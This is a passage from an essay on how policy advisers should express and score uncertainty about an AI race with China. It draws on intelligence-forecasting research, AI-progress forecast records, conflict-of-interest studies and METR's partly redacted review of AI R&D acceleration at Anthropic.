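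Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tell this story and then test whether numbers do better than phrases. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. One of the 380 questions was whether North Korea would set off a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced each percentage with a coarser one, as if the forecaster had only a few phrases to choose from. This made the forecasts less accurate with two, three or seven categories, and the loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme probabilities or short-term questions.

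American intelligence analysts use seven categories of likelihood. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards, defines "very unlikely" as a chance of 5 to 20 per cent. Suppose an official has worked out that a sprint makes sense only if the chance that China is sprinting exceeds 10 per cent. The official could not decide from a rating of "very unlikely", because the threshold lies inside that range. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies warnings of mass killing, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. Many of the dangers in an AI race would also be rare.

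The usual objection to numerical estimates is that they make guesswork look like science. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council said it avoided precise figures because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral consequences of probabilistic precision*, by Friedman and two colleagues, tested this objection on national security professionals and found it partly right. People who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to wait for further information. But people who had to produce numbers became more overconfident, especially if they were poor forecasters.

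Words also let readers keep the opinion they already had. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* describes an experiment in which people read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. Their estimates closely tracked their own forecasts. An official who already believes in a race may therefore read one into a carefully worded report that does not mention one.

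The other advantage of a numerical forecast is that it can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. Lower scores are better, so forecasters are penalised heavily for false confidence but not rewarded for being noncommittal.

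Intelligence agencies seldom keep such scores. One exception was a Canadian unit that gave most of its forecasts a probability, from 0 to 10 out of 10. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) had experts check 1,514 of the unit's forecasts from 2005 to 2011. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts had put the probability above 50 per cent for an event that happened or below 50 per cent for one that didn't. Their average Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.074. Forecasting the overall rate of such events every time would have scored 0.24.

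The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They tended to give a 75 per cent chance to events that happened about 90 per cent of the time. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes found that moving each forecast closer to certainty, for instance from 75 to 90 per cent, reduced the average error in the probabilities from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose the size of the adjustment using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones.

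This is almost the reverse of the missile gap, in which analysts with good credentials were confident and wrong. One difference is that the Canadian forecasts mostly covered a year or less, while the missile estimates extended several years ahead. Another is that researchers can score a forecast only if they can convert its wording into a probability. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study, could not use 1,609 of its 3,622 forecasts for this reason, and it could not have used a phrase like "missile gap" either. The remaining forecasts were very accurate, and the study found no support for the suspicion that the questions were simply easy.

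Scoring also requires an outcome that somebody can observe. It took a satellite to show how many missiles the Soviets had, and a secret Chinese programme might stay secret for years. A government can still score its advisers on related questions that will be settled sooner, such as how many chips Huawei will sell next year or when a Chinese model will reach a given test score. An adviser who does badly on those deserves less trust on the question that nobody can check. Brief training can also improve forecasts. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in the tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied.

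### Most AI forecasts were too low

Scoring forecasts can expose complacency as well as alarm. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with what had happened over the previous 18 months, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd concluded that the public and "superforecasters", the people with the best records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

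| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

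Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the result suits the view he is known for. But he included his own mistakes. He had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". The misses are also less independent than they look, because people who expected progress to slow down again after it sped up in 2024 were wrong about several questions for that one reason. Similarly, a single assumption about Soviet missiles led to a series of low forecasts in the 1960s.

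The best-known aggressive forecast, a scenario called AI 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that AI had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July they had raised the figure to about 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual revenue was about $65 billion.

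These results weaken the case for protecting governments by having them ignore interested parties. The company heads had the most to gain from optimism, yet their predictions were more accurate than those of the superforecasters, who had no product to sell. But Todd scored predictions of how fast AI would improve, not who would be ahead. If American and Chinese models both improve faster than expected, the gap between them may stay the same, so a company's good record in predicting the pace of progress is little reason to trust its warnings about China.

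### Standards and checklists

Numbers cannot help an adviser who never considered the right possibility. In February 1960, for example, the agencies overlooked the possibility that the Soviets might build hardly any missiles. Directive 203, issued in 2007, is meant to prevent this kind of mistake by requiring analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain why a judgment has changed. An analyst who followed it could not have estimated the size of a bomber fleet from a factory's floor space without listing the second shift and the second plant as assumptions.

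Analysts do not always follow the standard they are given. The directive tells them to keep probability, the chance that something is true, separate from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence. Friedman and colleagues looked at the agencies' 2017 report on Russian interference in the American presidential election. The report included a guide to fourteen probability phrases, but its main judgments used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could see that the agencies disagreed, but not whether their probabilities were 95 and 85 per cent or 95 and 60.

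Agencies also teach a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws up a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. This should counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. A US government handbook from 2009 and a British one from 2013 recommend the method, but Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that hardly anyone had tested it.

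An experiment randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with a known right answer. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Analysts using it were also less likely to take account of how common each possibility was to begin with. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) had already reported that the group using the method was slightly less accurate than the other group. The two papers describe the same experiment, so they count as one small trial.

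An example with invented numbers shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose that 5 per cent of countries in China's position would be running a secret crash programme, and that satellite pictures show an unexplained data centre. Suppose also that 60 per cent of countries with a crash programme would have such a data centre, and 20 per cent of those without. In the table, the data centre counts against the innocent explanation, so a crash programme comes out ahead. But of 1,000 countries in China's position, 50 would have a programme and 30 of those would have the data centre, as would 190 of the 950 without a programme. The data centre therefore raises the chance of a crash programme from 5 per cent to 30 in 220, or about 14 per cent, which is still unlikely.

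Dhami and colleagues point out that the method departs from the laws of probability when the explanations are not equally likely at the start. It also has no good way to handle evidence that shares a source. Khrushchev's boast about mass production and a newspaper article repeating it would each get a mark. Listing the possible explanations, the method's first step, may still be worthwhile. The trial tested the whole method, so it cannot show whether that step would have helped in 1960.

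In the same experiment, accuracy did improve a good deal when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaged several people's answers. But averaging cannot correct an error that everybody shares. The three American forecasts for mid-1961 averaged about 133 launchers, while the actual number was four.

### Opponents on the same evidence

A second team might catch the first team's shared assumption if its own members do not hold it, but Team B showed that this achieves little when nobody has to decide which team is right. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together, write down before seeing the results which findings would count against each of them, and publish jointly.

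The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people in two groups. One group, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the other, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. They spent weeks looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group had moved much by the end. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, from about 20.

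This did not produce agreement, but it did show that the two groups had not simply misunderstood each other and that very little evidence due before 2030 would settle their disagreement. A government therefore had little reason to keep waiting for the experts to agree.

The method would better suit the dispute over whether Chinese companies that buy American chips will stay dependent on them, because its predictions can be checked sooner. Before a sale, supporters and opponents could each write down what share of leading Chinese models they expect companies to train on Huawei's chips two years later. Getting them to agree to this would be difficult, because an adviser whose influence depends on being certain has little to gain from naming the result that would prove him wrong.

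### Disclosure of interests

Readers can allow for an adviser's interests only if they know about them, and often they do not. In 2025 the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, reported that more than a third of the fifty leading American think tanks it examined did not reveal their donors. Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and most people assume it does no harm.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested that assumption in "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005). Volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. The rest earned more if the guess was high, and the experimenters told some of the guessers about this. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested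 about $20 when the guesser didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when the guesser did.

The guessers discounted the advice when they knew about the advisers' interest, but not by enough, and their guesses ended up higher than without disclosure. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. They may also have felt that exaggerating was fair because the guessers had been warned. Either could happen in Washington. If everyone knows that a chipmaker paid for a report, for example, its author may feel free to make it more one-sided.

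The advisers in this experiment were strangers to the guessers and had no reputation to lose, unlike a think tank that hopes to testify again. They also could not choose to avoid their conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice in "Nothing to Declare" (2014), and found that those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. Disclosure therefore seems to work better at deterring advisers from taking the money than at warning readers, who learn the direction of the bias but not its size.

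Governments can go further and keep people with an interest out of the decision. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, chaired ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. In the summer of 2026 he accepted a senior job at Anthropic and planned to remain chair. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from its chair to the government, called this "a clear conflict of interest". The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed in August that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. But he announced the job on 2 September and resigned from ARIA four days later. During his last two months there, ARIA could make no partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

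Recusal rules do more than disclosure, because nobody has to guess how much to discount the advice. But they also deprive an advisory body of the adviser's knowledge on the subjects he knows best. A chairman who leaves the room whenever AI comes up cannot do the job if much of the body's work concerns AI.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

All these safeguards work better if other people can see the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, argued that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She wrote that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but could form their own view of what the evidence meant and tell a good evaluator from a friendly one. She accepted that trade secrets would prevent complete openness.

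METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic finding out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The argument that a small lead in AI will last depends on this kind of feedback. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But they wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

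METR published enough to show how uncertain its estimate was. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. It also listed reasons the true figure might be higher or lower, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

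METR also disclosed that it took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing capacity between safety and making models more capable.

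Anthropic's own report from August suggests that METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was worth publishing, even with most of its best evidence missing. In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The public statement was accurate but much more reassuring than the private one, and nobody outside would have known this without METR. METR's evaluators agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought its models might already have crossed an early warning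 threshold.

Still, people who doubt METR's conclusion cannot test it. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report, and the company refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chairman replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety.

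If the race is real, Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, since a method that doubles the speed of research would help any rival who read about it. But a company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that it merely found embarrassing, and an outsider cannot tell the difference. Eisenhower had a similar problem with the U-2. Openness could also make a race more dangerous, because in some models both sides take more risks once they learn that they are close.

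Showing the evidence to a few people in confidence, as Byrne proposed, avoids most of these problems, but it helps only if some of those people are inclined to disagree, as few at RAND were in the 1950s. Agencies could go further and publish their disagreements. In August 1960 they could have told Congress, without saying where any of the numbers came from, that their forecasts for mid-1961 were 50, 150 and 200 launchers. That would have shown the Soviets how well their bluff was working, but it would also have shown senators that the experts disagreed by a factor of four.

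### One claim rewritten

Suppose an adviser tells a Senate committee in December 2026 that "China is six months from overtaking us". This could mean that China will overtake the United States in six months, or that Chinese models are now six months behind. If they are behind and improve no faster than American models, they will never overtake them. On general tests the best Chinese model was in fact about three months behind. To catch up by June, Chinese developers would have to make nine months of American progress in six months, which is one and a half times the American pace.

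A careful adviser might write this instead. The measurements are real, but the probabilities and the adviser's interests are invented:

> We put the chance that a Chinese company will have the best publicly available AI model on 5 June 2027 at 7 per cent. Our three analysts' separate estimates ranged from 3 to 15 per cent. The best Chinese model is about three months behind on general tests and probably four to seven months behind in hacking, though public tests may overstate Chinese models' abilities. China has roughly a seventh to a ninth of America's computing capacity, but that figure depends on guesses about smuggled chips. Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. We have found no sign of a state crash programme and put the chance that a secret one exists at 5 per cent, with a range of 2 to 15. That estimate is mostly judgment, and we have seen no classified evidence. A foundation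 that supports export controls pays a third of our budget, and one of our analysts owns shares in an American chipmaker. We would at least double the 7 per cent figure if a Chinese model came within a month of the best American one on private tests, and the 5 per cent figure if Beijing took control of private companies' chips. If the gap on private tests is more than nine months in March, we will have overestimated China. We will review both figures on 5 March 2027 and publish our scores.

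Advice prepared this way takes longer to write, because three people have to make estimates before they talk to each other and somebody has to find out which sources rely on the same data. In a crisis there may be no time for that, but an adviser can still give a number and say how little evidence supports it.

It probably also reduces an adviser's influence. A senator can repeat the first version from memory, while the second is hard to sum up in a headline. A competing adviser who sounds certain may get the meeting, and anybody who wants a larger budget can quote the 15 per cent and leave out the rest. When the agencies improved their method in 1960, some senators took the change as a trick. Advisers who say in advance that they may revise their figures will at least find revisions easier to explain.

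Advisers can also be too cautious. The Canadian analysts were most timid on the most important questions. A range of 1 to 60 per cent would protect an adviser from criticism but would be too wide to be useful. Publishing scores discourages such caution, because a forecaster who always says 50 per cent will score worse than one who knows something about the subject.

The rewritten claim is less alarming than the original, but it does not justify complacency. The analysts' estimates of the chance of a secret crash programme range from 2 to 15 per cent. If an official's threshold for a sprint is 10 per cent, that disagreement could change the decision, and the sensible next step is to pay for better evidence about how Beijing uses its chips. Even a 5 per cent chance may justify cheap precautions, such as protecting the files of American models from theft. The review date also matters, because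 many of the forecasts that Todd scored were out of date within months. An adviser who reassured the committee in December and did not look again for a year could miss the change it was worried about.
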